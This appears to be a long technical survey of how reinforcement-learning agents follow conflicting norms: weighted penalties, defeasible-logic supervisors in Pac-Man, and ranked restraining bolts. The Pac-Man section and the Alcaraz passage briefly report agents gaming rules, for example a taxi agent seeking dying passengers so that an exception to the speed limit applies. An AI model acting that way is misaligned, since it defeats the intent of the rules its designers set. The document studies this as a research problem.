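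This result is strange for a cleaning robot, and it depends on the discount factor. If the factor were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty would be 200 for leaving the glass forever and 3.98 for the interruption. Vacuuming would then carry the lower penalty, although nobody had changed their judgment of how bad damage or dirt is.

Kasenberg and Scheutz present the four scenarios as a proof of concept and consider the robot's behaviour reasonable. The scenarios show that the software makes the trade-offs the weights imply. The simulation did not test whether people would make the same trade-offs.

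### The price of an injury

The same arithmetic limits how far the robot will go to protect people. Suppose it must either give up cleaning for ever or take a one-off risk p of injuring the person. Giving up carries a penalty of 100, and taking the risk carries an expected penalty of 40,000 × p. The robot therefore takes the risk whenever p is below 100/40,000, or 0.25 per cent. If it faced 400 such choices at that level of risk, it would injure one person on average.

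For harms that are certain and immediate, these weights work like a strict ranking. Suspending all three other norms forever would carry a total penalty of 20,600, about half the penalty for one injury, so no amount of dirt, damage and interruption could justify injuring someone now. The robot trades people's safety for cleanliness only when the injury is uncertain or far in the future.

The planning algorithm is more cautious than the arithmetic in the scenarios, which multiplies 40,000 by the probability of an injury. If the robot keeps the injury norm while taking a risk, it may end up in a state where that norm's automaton is permanently broken. The algorithm gives such states the highest possible penalty, about 4 million points with these four norms. This lowers the highest acceptable risk a hundredfold, to about 0.0025 per cent, but the robot will still risk an injury to keep the floors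 clean.

One may object that no amount of cleaning justifies risking a person's safety. A defender of weights can reply that every robot that moves among people puts them at some risk, and that a strict ranking kept the delivery robot in the doorway. Weights make explicit how much risk the robot accepts for how much cleaning, so others can inspect and change the trade-off. On the simple arithmetic, a designer who wants to accept no more than one chance in a million of an injury would raise its weight to 100 million. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent with explicit norms can refer to them when it justifies an action, even when the norms conflict.

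The defender is right that there has to be some threshold, but nobody chose this one. The 0.25 per cent follows from the weights of 1 and 40,000 and the discount factor of 0.99. If a designer raised the factor to 0.999 to give future rewards more weight, the robot would lose 1,000 points by giving up cleaning, and the threshold for risk of injury would rise tenfold to 2.5 per cent. Anyone who sets weights like these should therefore calculate the risks they imply and check whether those are acceptable.

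Kasenberg and Scheutz's theoretical scheme uses weights only among norms of equal rank. If the injury norm ranked above the cleaning norm, the robot would not trade one against the other. But the vacuum robot uses weights for all four norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz leave strict rankings to future work.

### Time, scale and knowledge

Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future breaches to keep the total penalty finite, though they admit that whether a wrong matters less because it comes later is debatable. With their numbers, an injury that is certain to happen 600 steps from now carries a penalty of about 96 points, less than the penalty for a room that stays dirty from now on. This is dangerous when the robot makes a decision it cannot reverse. If it can still prevent the injury later, it will, because the penalty grows as the injury gets closer.

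They consider two alternatives to discounting. The robot could plan for a fixed number of steps, but then it would ignore everything after the last one. Or it could minimise the average penalty per step over unlimited time, but then temporary breaches would not count, and even an injury would not change the average if it happened only once.

The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm doubles the number of "keep" and "suspend" combinations, so every physical action becomes 16 actions with four norms and more than a million with twenty. The combined model also needs a state for every combination of automaton states. The method is manageable for four norms in two rooms but would not be for a traffic code.

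Finally, the algorithm needs the exact probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. The robot's model includes a one-in-eight chance that the person changes rooms, and the algorithm guarantees a low expected cost only if that figure is right. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that agents rarely have such complete knowledge in practice.

### Where the weights come from

In the 2018 design, someone has to write down the norms and choose their weights. Designers can also calculate the weights from a ranking of the norms, as with the merchant agent described below, or infer them from behaviour.

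Kasenberg and Scheutz developed a method for inferring weights. They call it inverse norm conflict resolution because it runs the planning problem backwards. As Scheutz and Little describe it, the method takes a given set of norms and recorded episodes of a teacher following them, then looks for the weights that best fit the teacher's behaviour. A companion method also searches for the norms themselves, preferring a small set that reproduces the behaviour as closely as possible.

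If a teacher waits three steps for the puddle to dry, the method can infer only that damage weighs at least 2.97 times as much as dirt. Ratios of 3, 200 and a million would all explain that choice. Narrowing the range requires examples of closer decisions, such as what the teacher does when a puddle takes a hundred steps to dry. Such examples are rare for safety, the weight that matters most, because a careful teacher seldom gets into a situation where somebody's safety conflicts with anything else.

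A more common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function instead. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) describes that function as presumably representing moral and social norms. The function does not represent each norm separately, so a designer cannot look up what the agent would accept in exchange for an injury.

People can also compare or rank behaviours instead of demonstrating them. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that learns weights inside temporal-logic formulas from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, and tests it on robot navigation and Formula 1 race data. The method preserves its safety guarantees while it learns, so it suits preferences among safe behaviours, whereas the vacuum robot needs weights to decide which norm to break.

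### Learning from demonstrations instead of weights

In 2025, Scheutz and Little wrote that the earlier methods had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains. Their new method uses no weights. The learner watches others perform a task and treats an action as obligatory in a given state if everyone it has seen in that state took that action. If they took different actions, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

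Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the agent had to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had a choice. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of its own training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. They report that the agent never broke a norm.

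The penalties are still there, because the demonstrator was itself a reinforcement learning agent that received 1,000 points for reaching the basket and lost 50 for each norm violation. The same penalty applied to all twelve norms in the simulation, including bans on shoplifting, bumping into walls and standing too close to other shoppers. If two norms had clashed, the demonstrator would have used these penalties to choose which one to break, and the learner would have recorded that violation as an obligation.

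The method also assumes that actions always have the intended result. If the agent ends up by chance in a position it has never seen anyone occupy, it treats the position as forbidden and cannot work out how to leave. The 2018 robot could handle such accidents by reinterpreting its history, if its model allowed for them.

### Weighing the worst case

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) keep the weights but drop the probabilities. Their agent faces a single decision, knows that its information is incomplete, and picks the option with the lowest worst-case total of weighted violations. They call this a sort of utilitarian perspective, since it combines all violations into one measure of harm.

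In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. The car should move right to let it pass, and the penalty for not doing so is 1. It must not move right if a cyclist is on that side, and the penalty for doing so is 2. The car does not know whether there is a cyclist. Staying where it is brings a penalty of 1 in any case, while moving right brings a penalty of 2 in the worst case, so the car stays. An agent that minimised the expected penalty, as the vacuum robot does, would move right whenever it thought the probability of a cyclist was below one half.

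Engesser and Ciabattoni defend using the worst case, arguing that an average is unjustified when the possibilities may not be equally likely. Under their approach, the vacuum robot would apply the full penalty of 40,000 to any injury it could not rule out, so it would no longer accept a 0.25 per cent risk to keep cleaning. But a remote possibility would then count as much as a probable one, so a car that could never completely rule out the presence of a cyclist would never make way for an ambulance.

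They also show that designers can remove this conflict by rewriting the norms in terms of what the car believes. The car should move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. The two conditions cannot both hold, so the weights no longer matter. If every norm depends only on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct, the decision that looks best to the agent is also the best one given the facts.

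Norms of this form are also easier to compute with. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem in which a solver must satisfy certain conditions and minimise the total weight of any others it violates. The translation takes polynomial time, so it avoids the combined model, which grows exponentially with the number of norms. The optimisation problem can still be hard in the worst case, but mature solvers exist for it. The trade-off is that the method cannot plan over time. It could compare waiting with vacuuming if somebody supplied the consequences, but it could not work out that the puddle will be gone in three steps. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or tested how well it handles large sets of norms.

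## A Pac-Man agent supervised by a logic of exceptions

Adding up weighted violations penalizes an agent for every rule it breaks, even when breaking the rule was right. Many legal and social rules, however, have exceptions. An ambulance driver who runs a red light on an emergency call owes no fine, because the ban does not apply to that trip.

Defeasible deontic logic, which Governatori and Rotolo introduced in 2008, is a formal language for rules with exceptions. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used it to stop a trained agent from breaking rules in the arcade game Pac-Man.

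### Proving and defeating an obligation

A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, a list of pairs recording which rule beats which. Every rule has conditions and a conclusion. A strict rule allows no exceptions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless another rule defeats it. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one, so designers use it for permissions, which lift a ban without requiring the banned action.

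Some rules, called constitutive rules, only define terms, in the form "x counts as y". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law. If turning right counts as proceeding, a ban on proceeding at a red light also covers right turns, unless a permission makes an exception.

Neufeld also describes a parent driving a dying child to hospital. The speed limit forbids speeding, but in this emergency the parent ought to speed. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not", the case looks like this:

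limit: driving ⇒ O(¬speed)

hospital: driving, dying child ⇒ O(speed)

hospital > limit

A proof that the parent ought to speed needs a rule with that conclusion whose conditions all hold. The hospital rule is one, because the parent is driving and the child is dying. The proof must also defeat every rule for the opposite conclusion, by showing either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger applicable rule overrides it. The only opposing rule here is the speed limit. Its condition holds, but the hospital rule overrides it, so the parent ought to speed.

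The opposite conclusion cannot be proved. The speed limit supports it, but the hospital rule opposes it, and no rule ranks above the hospital rule. On the way home, when the child is out of danger, the hospital rule no longer applies, so the speed limit holds again without being edited.

If the hospital rule were a defeater, the parent would be allowed to speed but not required to. If the speed limit were strict, it would hold despite the emergency. If nobody had ranked the two rules, each would block the other and neither obligation would follow. The conflict would not affect obligations about other actions, so this logic avoids deontic explosion.

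Temporal logic can express exceptions too. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer can write an exception into a rule's conditions, as in "never speed unless a child is dying". But the designer then has to list every exception inside the general rule and rewrite that rule whenever a new exception turns up.

### From legal tie-breakers to a superiority relation

The logic takes the superiority relation as given, so someone has to decide which rule beats which. The three tie-breakers that Joyce lists from legal tradition can guide this choice by favoring the rule from the higher authority, the later rule, or the more specific rule. A designer can label each rule with an authority and a date, while specificity can be determined from the rules' conditions. For example, the hospital rule has all the conditions of the speed limit plus one more. A program can then compare every two rules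 with contradictory conclusions and add the pair to the superiority relation whenever a tie-breaker picks a winner.

The tie-breakers can disagree, as they did for the delivery robot. Suppose parliament passed the speed limit in 2010 and a city council added the hospital rule in 2020. The hospital rule is later and more specific, but the speed limit comes from the higher authority. If the program added all the resulting pairs, each rule would beat the other, and the logic would prove both that the parent must speed and that the parent must not. So the designer also has to rank the tie-breakers, for example authority first, then specificity, then date.

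Even a fixed order of tie-breakers can fail. Suppose one authority issued two exceptions for dying children in 2010, one for towns and one for night-time, and two general bans on speeding in 2020 for the same two settings. Each exception overrides the ban for its own setting because it is more specific. Neither the town exception nor the night-time ban is more specific than the other, so the ban wins because it is later. The town ban overrides the night-time exception for the same reason. At night in a town, with a dying child in the car, the four rules override one another in a circle, and the logic again proves both obligations. A designer has to find such circles and break them by hand.

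### A supervisor between the agent and its moves

In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze to eat food pellets while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special "power" pellet scares the ghosts, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. Each food pellet earns 10 points, a win earns 500, and every move loses one point. The team gave the agent a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts, so the agent must forgo up to 800 points.

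The normative supervisor is a monitor placed between the game and the agent's policy. At every move, it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves are available, and translates this information into facts. The vegan rule does not mention moves, so constitutive rules specify which moves count as eating a ghost. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it. The team included any move that could end in contact because the ghosts wander at random.

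A theorem prover called SPINdle then derives which moves the rules forbid, and the supervisor removes those moves from the list. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest expected score. Unlike a shield, the supervisor works out the forbidden moves again at each step, so designers can change the rules without retraining the agent.

Sometimes the rules forbid every move, and the supervisor has to look for the lesser evil. It takes each move in turn, adds the assumption that this move is obligatory, and runs the prover again. From the prover's log it calculates

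score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

and passes the moves with the highest score to the policy. The idea comes from Kumārila, an Indian philosopher of the seventh century. He discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas, the sacred texts, and the principle he considered prefers the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

This score treats all rules as equally serious, so a ban on killing counts no more than a ban on parking. It also depends on how the designer phrases the rules. Splitting one ban into two can double the effect of breaking it, much as a change of units altered the delivery robot's decision in the doorway.

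### Vegan, vegetarian and cautious games

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested several rule sets on an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The 20-by-11-cell maze held 97 food pellets, a blue ghost and an orange ghost. The agent trained on 250 games, then played 1,000 under each rule set.

| Rule set | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
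|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, about 790 orange |
| Vegan, and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and avoid whole areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then no ban | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then that colour allowed | 90.6% | 1,216 | 68 |

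The vegan rule prevented almost all ghost-eating and hardly changed the share of games won. In the 2021 tests, after shorter training, the vegan version of this agent ate no ghosts in 100 games. The 43 ghosts eaten in the longer test show that 100 games are too few to rule out rare failures.

The team proved that only two situations leave the vegan agent without a compliant move. Pac-Man can be caught between two scared ghosts, or a scared ghost can block the only way out of a dead end. Nearly all the recorded violations were of the first type. A supervisor that checks one move at a time cannot prevent them, because once Pac-Man is trapped, every remaining move may lead to contact.

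The rules also missed the case where Pac-Man reached a power pellet at the same moment as a ghost. No rule forbade the move because the ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose it, but the game made the ghost scared before resolving the collision, so Pac-Man could eat it. In an early batch of 100 vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. The team added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from four risky places whenever a ghost was near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next batch.

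The same remedy can ruin the agent's performance if it is applied too broadly. A vegan Pac-Man that never eats power pellets never faces a scared ghost. It could in theory still win, because the game does not require those pellets, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games. The ban created four new places in the maze where ghosts could trap it, and the supervisor blocked power pellets even when Pac-Man would die without one. The policy also did not account for the ban, so it kept ranking the forbidden direction first. When standing still ranked second, Pac-Man could stay in place until a ghost arrived.

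Two of the rule sets used defeaters to lift the ban after a first violation. With the ban lifted entirely, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, more than twice as many as under the plain vegan rule. Because the agent was still learning from its rewards and could collect more of them after a violation, it more often ended up in situations where it had to eat a ghost. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games the rules, for example by bringing about a state where an exception applies. If a taxi agent were allowed to speed when carrying a dying passenger, it would have an incentive to look for such passengers.

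Neufeld and colleagues also tried the contrary-to-duty rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When they applied it to a recorded situation in which every action broke the vegan rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still, because moving east or west would have broken both rules.

These games are more a test of what happens when every possible action breaks a rule than of which rule wins when two contradict each other. The basic vegan rule set contains only prohibitions, so none of its rules contradict each other and its superiority relation is empty. Neufeld and colleagues leave richer conflicts to future work.

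### Filtering moves and punishing violations

A supervisor that only filters moves can leave the agent with a bad plan. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn round, although a car that had planned its route using the rule from the start would have gone another way. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally.

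In 2022 Neufeld therefore used the same theorem prover during training. The agent received a penalty whenever it chose a move that the rules forbade. It learned its expected penalties separately from its expected game score, and one version of the method compared scores only among moves with the lowest expected penalty. In that version, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because doubling it doubles every expected penalty and leaves the order of the moves unchanged.

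Neufeld compared the methods on a miniature game with 15 cells, one ghost and 11 food pellets. The agents trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Filtering only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Filtering prevented every violation, but it often removed a move the agent's plan depended on. Training produced a better plan but allowed many violations. Combining the two won the most games and scored highest, and the only violation was the accident with the power pellet.

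The strict version of the training method did not carry over to the large maze, where the agent had to estimate its expected penalties from a few features of the situation. Pac-Man learned to stay at its starting position because it could not break the rule there.

### Why one penalty was not enough

The first training method gave every forbidden move the same penalty, however serious the violation. Suppose an agent must do *a*, and must do *b* if it fails to do *a*. If *a* is unavailable, the agent should choose *b* over any other action *c*. But an agent can take only one action at a time, so the obligation to do *a* forbids both *b* and *c*. Both bring the same penalty, so the agent picks whichever earns more reward.

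Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, demonstrated the fault with the merchant in the forest. The merchant correctly entered only the dangerous area it could not avoid, but there it fought the bandits instead of negotiating, because both actions brought the same penalty and fighting was more profitable.

Her remedy, violation counting, first changes what counts as a violation. The earlier method checked only whether the rules forbade the chosen action. Under the new one, a violation is any obligation that the prover can establish but cannot show to be fulfilled. A merchant who fights in a dangerous area commits two violations, being there and failing to negotiate, while one who hands over its goods commits only one.

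The trained agent then chooses an action in three stages. It keeps the actions with the best expected compliance over the whole journey, narrows these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and takes the most rewarding one. Using this procedure, the merchant handed over its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it entered one because avoiding that area would have forced it through two others later.

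The new definition also removed a false conflict. For example, the merchant might be able to negotiate either by unloading its goods or by singing. The old method had to turn "counts as" rules into obligations or prohibitions on particular actions, so it would have required the merchant to do both, which it cannot do at once. Under the new definition, either action fulfils the duty to negotiate.

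The method cannot resolve several kinds of conflict. Its forecast for the whole journey counts the steps on which the agent breaks any rule, not the number of rules broken. An agent would therefore prefer a single step with five violations to two steps with one violation each. Neufeld also notes that the superiority relation applies only to rules whose conclusions directly contradict each other, which the delivery robot's distance and exit rules do not. Waiting and edging past each break one of these rules, so they tie even if the designer considers distance far more important. She suggests adding weights for such cases, but somebody would have to choose them, as with restraining bolts.

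Violations of directly contradictory rules can also go uncounted. If nobody has ranked the rules, the prover can establish neither obligation, so it finds no violation whatever the agent does, as if both actions were permitted.

The count also does not settle a question Neufeld raised in 2022. Speeding to the hospital with a dying child counts as full compliance, because the hospital rule defeats the speed limit. Neufeld considers this right when the emergency is outside the agent's control. She would consider some punishment appropriate if the agent's own actions led to the conflict, but the logic does not record how the conflict arose.

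### A table in place of the prover

Running a theorem prover at every step slows training, and many of its calculations are repeats. Neufeld's normative filter counts the violations in advance. It stores a count in a table for each action under every combination of the labels that the rules mention, such as "attacked" or "has wood". The agent can then look up the count during training or use the table to filter its actions.

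Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. The table cut the time for 3,000 training games from about 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds, and by 500 games it had already saved more time than it took to build. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional label. Ten labels give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion, and the prover would have to check each one with every action. Many of these combinations may never occur, and Neufeld suggests removing them, but her algorithm does not yet do so.

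### A robot arm under eleven rules

Pac-Man's supervisor receives exact positions from the game. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a simulated robot arm that has to infer positions from camera images. The arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid. A learned world model predicts what each push will do, and a second component reads the cube's position from the prediction. The logic then determines whether the planned push is legal.

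One rule forbids the robot from entering the centre cell. A second permits entry when a sign is green, and the superiority relation ranks this permission above the ban. A third obliges the robot to enter when a sign is red, which conflicts with the ban, and neither of those two rules ranks above the other. A fourth rule handles this conflict by obliging the robot to stop moving, so the designers have written the fallback action into the rule set.

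Over 400 runs, an agent that discarded illegal pushes kept the whole cube out of illegal cells 64.7 per cent of the time, 5.9 times as often as an agent without the rules. Errors in predicting and reading the cube's position caused part of the shortfall. Adding a safety margin for this uncertainty raised the figure to 88.7 per cent, though the robot still broke the rules in about one run in nine.

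Waldner and colleagues also found that a single rule can be faithfully translated into movement in several ways. A ban on a cell might apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and it might apply at fixed moments or along the entire path. The choice drastically changed how often the robot complied. The superiority relation cannot settle this choice, because it determines which rule wins but not what that rule requires.

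### Readable rules and the work behind them

People usually argue for this kind of supervisor because it is transparent. The Pac-Man evidence supports this for the step from facts to verdict. The prover logs whether each rule was applied, defeated or irrelevant, and the supervisor stores a report whenever no move complies. The team used these reports to find the traps in the maze and to write new rules.

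Training loses much of this advantage, because the agent's learned values don't record which rule produced them. Neufeld proposes running the prover again whenever the agent breaks a rule, to give designers a report of why the action was a violation. The report could not explain why the agent had learned to choose that action.

Both the prover and the agent also need the right description of the situation. In one of the 2022 tests, Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts in the large maze. An agent that only had its moves filtered ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. An agent trained with penalties ate almost none of either colour. The rules were correct, but this agent's learning features did not distinguish the two colours. After Neufeld changed the features to distinguish them, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts, but it still ate 20 orange ones.

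Someone has to supply these labels, as well as the rules, the exceptions and the definitions that connect them to actions. Even the ban on eating ghosts needed a separate definition for each direction of movement. Alcaraz criticises Neufeld's training method for requiring so much expert knowledge. He proposes a system in which several advisers, representing different stakeholders, argue about whether a norm applies. To reduce the burden on designers, his system extracts the exceptions from data about past behaviour.

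The user still has to supply the norm itself. Behavioural data alone also cannot show which departures from a norm were justified. If most drivers speed on an empty road at night, a program could learn this as an exception to the speed limit, even though the law has no such exception.

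## A merchant agent whose norms are strictly ranked

The superiority relation in defeasible logic ranks two rules only if they directly contradict each other, and methods that use weights need a way to set them. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan addressed both problems in their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several goals and keeps a separate score for each. In their method, the designer ranks all the norms from most to least important, and an algorithm calculates the smallest punishments that will make a learning agent respect the ranking. They tested it on the merchant who crosses a bandit-ridden forest to reach a market.

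### From rewarding obedience to punishing violations

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the restraining bolt, a reinforcement learning method named after a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. An authority writes formulas in temporal logic and sets a reward that the agent earns for satisfying each one. The agent and the authority may describe the world in different terms. For example, a robot's state might include only its coordinates and battery level, while the authority's formulas refer to people and fire exits.

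As with the vacuum robot, each formula becomes an automaton, and the agent learns what to do for each combination of its own state and the automata's states.

Rewarding obedience works badly for norms that apply only sometimes. An agent that must not take wood from trees obeys this norm at every step it spends away from trees, so it earns the reward for doing nothing. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues calculated the effect on a small map. The merchant earned 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivered to the market, with a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the wood brought 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, so the reward r for obedience had to satisfy

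r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1

But if r was above 60.0, the merchant did better by staying in a dangerous area and making hopeless attempts to escape, because it collected r at every extra step. No reward could make it both leave the tree alone and finish its journey.

The normative restraining bolt punishes violations rather than rewarding compliance, so an agent gains nothing by prolonging a journey on which no norm applies. The automaton resets after a violation, so a second violation brings a second punishment. A permission carries a reward that cancels the punishment in the cases the permission covers.

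### What it means to respect the ranking

The 2025 method treats each norm as a separate objective. A policy's value on a norm is the negative of the expected discounted number of violations from a given state onwards, so the best possible value is zero.

If the norms never conflict, one policy can have the best achievable value on all of them. Neufeld and colleagues call such a policy maximally compliant. They first prove that it minimises the discounted count of violations of every norm, then that it exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. When norms conflict, this condition fails, and the agent uses the ranking to decide which norm takes priority.

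The goal is then a prioritized compliance policy, which the definition finds by elimination. Let Π₁ be the set of all policies and let norm 1 be the most important. Then

Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ with the best value on norm 1 in every state

Π₃ = the policies in Π₂ with the best value on norm 2 in every state

and so on down the list. Any policy that survives the last round is a prioritized compliance policy. The agent's own task ranks below every norm, so profit only decides between survivors. The third theorem proves that at least one policy always survives, however badly the norms conflict, provided that the designer has put them in a total order. A footnote adds that the framework can handle some partial orders, in which certain norms have no rank relative to each other.

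### Computing the punishments

At each step, the agent learns from a single number, its task reward minus the punishments for any violations. The algorithm therefore has to convert the ranking into weights before training begins.

It starts with convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state. The convex hull version stores a list of value vectors, each containing a policy's values on all the norms and on the task. A policy's vector is on the list if some choice of weights would make that policy the best, so the algorithm solves the problem for all possible weights at once.

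Next it picks from the list the vector V* that belongs to the prioritized compliance policy. A linear program, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints, then finds the weights r₁ to r_N:

minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to w · V*(s) ≥ w · V(s) + ε for every other vector V on the list, and every rᵢ > 0

Here w is the list of weights (r₁, …, r_N, 1), where the final 1 is the task's weight, and ε is a small positive margin. Each constraint requires the desired policy to beat one rival policy.

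According to the fourth theorem, any policy that is optimal under these weights is a prioritized compliance policy, but the agent still has to learn an optimal policy. To save time, the software checks the constraints only for the merchant's starting square, so the constraints compare whole journeys from that square. Value iteration in its usual form also needs the probabilities of each action's results. Somebody must therefore know these probabilities to set the merchant's punishments, although the merchant can then learn by trial and error without them.

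### The higher norm gets the smaller weight

In the main experiment, the merchant's first norm was to reach the market before sundown and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, ranked in that order, it crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second, even though the route through it offered more resources.

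The algorithm gave the sundown norm a weight of 15.5 and the danger norm a weight of 57.5. The sundown norm is more important but has the smaller weight because of what the linear program minimises. In an invented version without discounting, suppose the merchant has the three options below and the margin ε is 1.

| Option | Misses sundown | Dangerous areas entered | Profit | Total with weights 17 and 56 |
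|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 | −17 |
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 40 | −16 |
| Long route | 0 | 2 | 95 | −17 |

The ranking favours the short route, which arrives on time through as few dangerous areas as possible. To beat the long route, the danger weight must offset 55 points of extra profit, so it has to be at least 56. To beat staying at home, the short route must make up the 56 points it loses in the dangerous area. Profit covers 40 of these, so the sundown norm needs to contribute only 17. This method sets each weight to the smallest penalty that outweighs the reward for breaking the norm, and the sundown weight can be small because profit already rewards going to market.

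The weights therefore preserve the ranking only for the rewards and map used to calculate them. If prices at the market doubled, the profits would be 80 and 190, and the totals with the old weights would be 24 for the short route and 78 for the long one. The merchant would take the long route and walk through a dangerous area it could have avoided. If prices halved, the short route would score 20 − 56 = −36, less than the −17 for staying at home, so the merchant would stay at home and break its most important norm. The same would happen on a map where the short route crossed three dangerous areas. To restore the ranking there, the designer would have to raise the sundown weight from 17 to 129, even though the norm's rank had not changed.

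When prices halve, the smallest sufficient weights are 9.5 and 28.5. The old weights of 17 and 56 are larger, but they fail because the danger weight is now too large compared with the sundown weight. A designer therefore can't assume that increasing any one punishment is safe.

### Handing over the goods, and a permission that starts late

A second experiment returned to the norms of avoiding danger and negotiating with bandits. The algorithm computed weights of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 the team had earlier set by hand. The merchant behaved as before, so the earlier punishments were about 1.7 and 1.8 times as large as necessary. The order of these two norms made no difference. Here the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the dilemma by staying at home.

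The small weight on danger is again a poor indication of how important danger is. A merchant that will have to surrender its goods already has a reason to avoid bandits, whereas a merchant that fights keeps everything it carries.

The third experiment changed the norms during the journey. The merchant was not allowed to take wood, and the computed weight for this ban was 88.1. After 15 steps, a new norm permitted the merchant to take wood if it had none, with a weight of −88.1 to cancel the punishment. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and took none from the others.

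The agent could suspend a norm because it learns a separate forecast of violations for each one. The software multiplies the suspended norm's forecast by zero when choosing an action. The designer may have to solve the linear program again but need not repeat the convex hull calculation. The forecasts assume that the agent will keep following the policy it learned. Switching a norm off therefore gives a policy at least as good as the old one for the remaining norms and the task, but not always the best available.

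These experiments cover one small map and at most two norms at a time, but computing the weights for sundown and danger still took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies on the list is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Five actions and ten states would allow almost ten million policies, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation and say that an agent that stores its forecasts in a table is unsuitable for complex environments.

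### When weights can replace a ranking

In the invented market, larger and more widely spaced weights would have worked under all three changes. With a penalty of a million points for missing sundown and a thousand for each dangerous area, the merchant takes the short route every time. A 1983 theorem by Sherali and Soyster supports this approach. As Neufeld and colleagues explain in a 2026 paper, if a ranked problem has a solution, there is some number b₀ such that the weights 1, b, b², b³ and so on, from the lowest objective to the highest, produce that solution for every b ≥ b₀.

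But b₀ depends on the problem, and for some preferences no number is large enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains why using expected utility theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single number. One condition, continuity, requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

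Ranking safety strictly first violates continuity. Let A be arriving on time, B arriving late and C killing a pedestrian. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But someone who puts safety strictly first prefers B to any gamble with a chance of C, however small, and prefers A for certain to B.

A weight cannot express this preference, because it always implies an acceptable risk, as the vacuum robot's weights did. Give arriving on time a value of 1, arriving late 0 and killing a pedestrian −M. If hurrying carries a probability p of a death, the agent prefers to be late only when

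(1 − p) × 1 − p × M < 0, that is, M > (1 − p)/p

However large M is, some value of p is small enough to break this condition.

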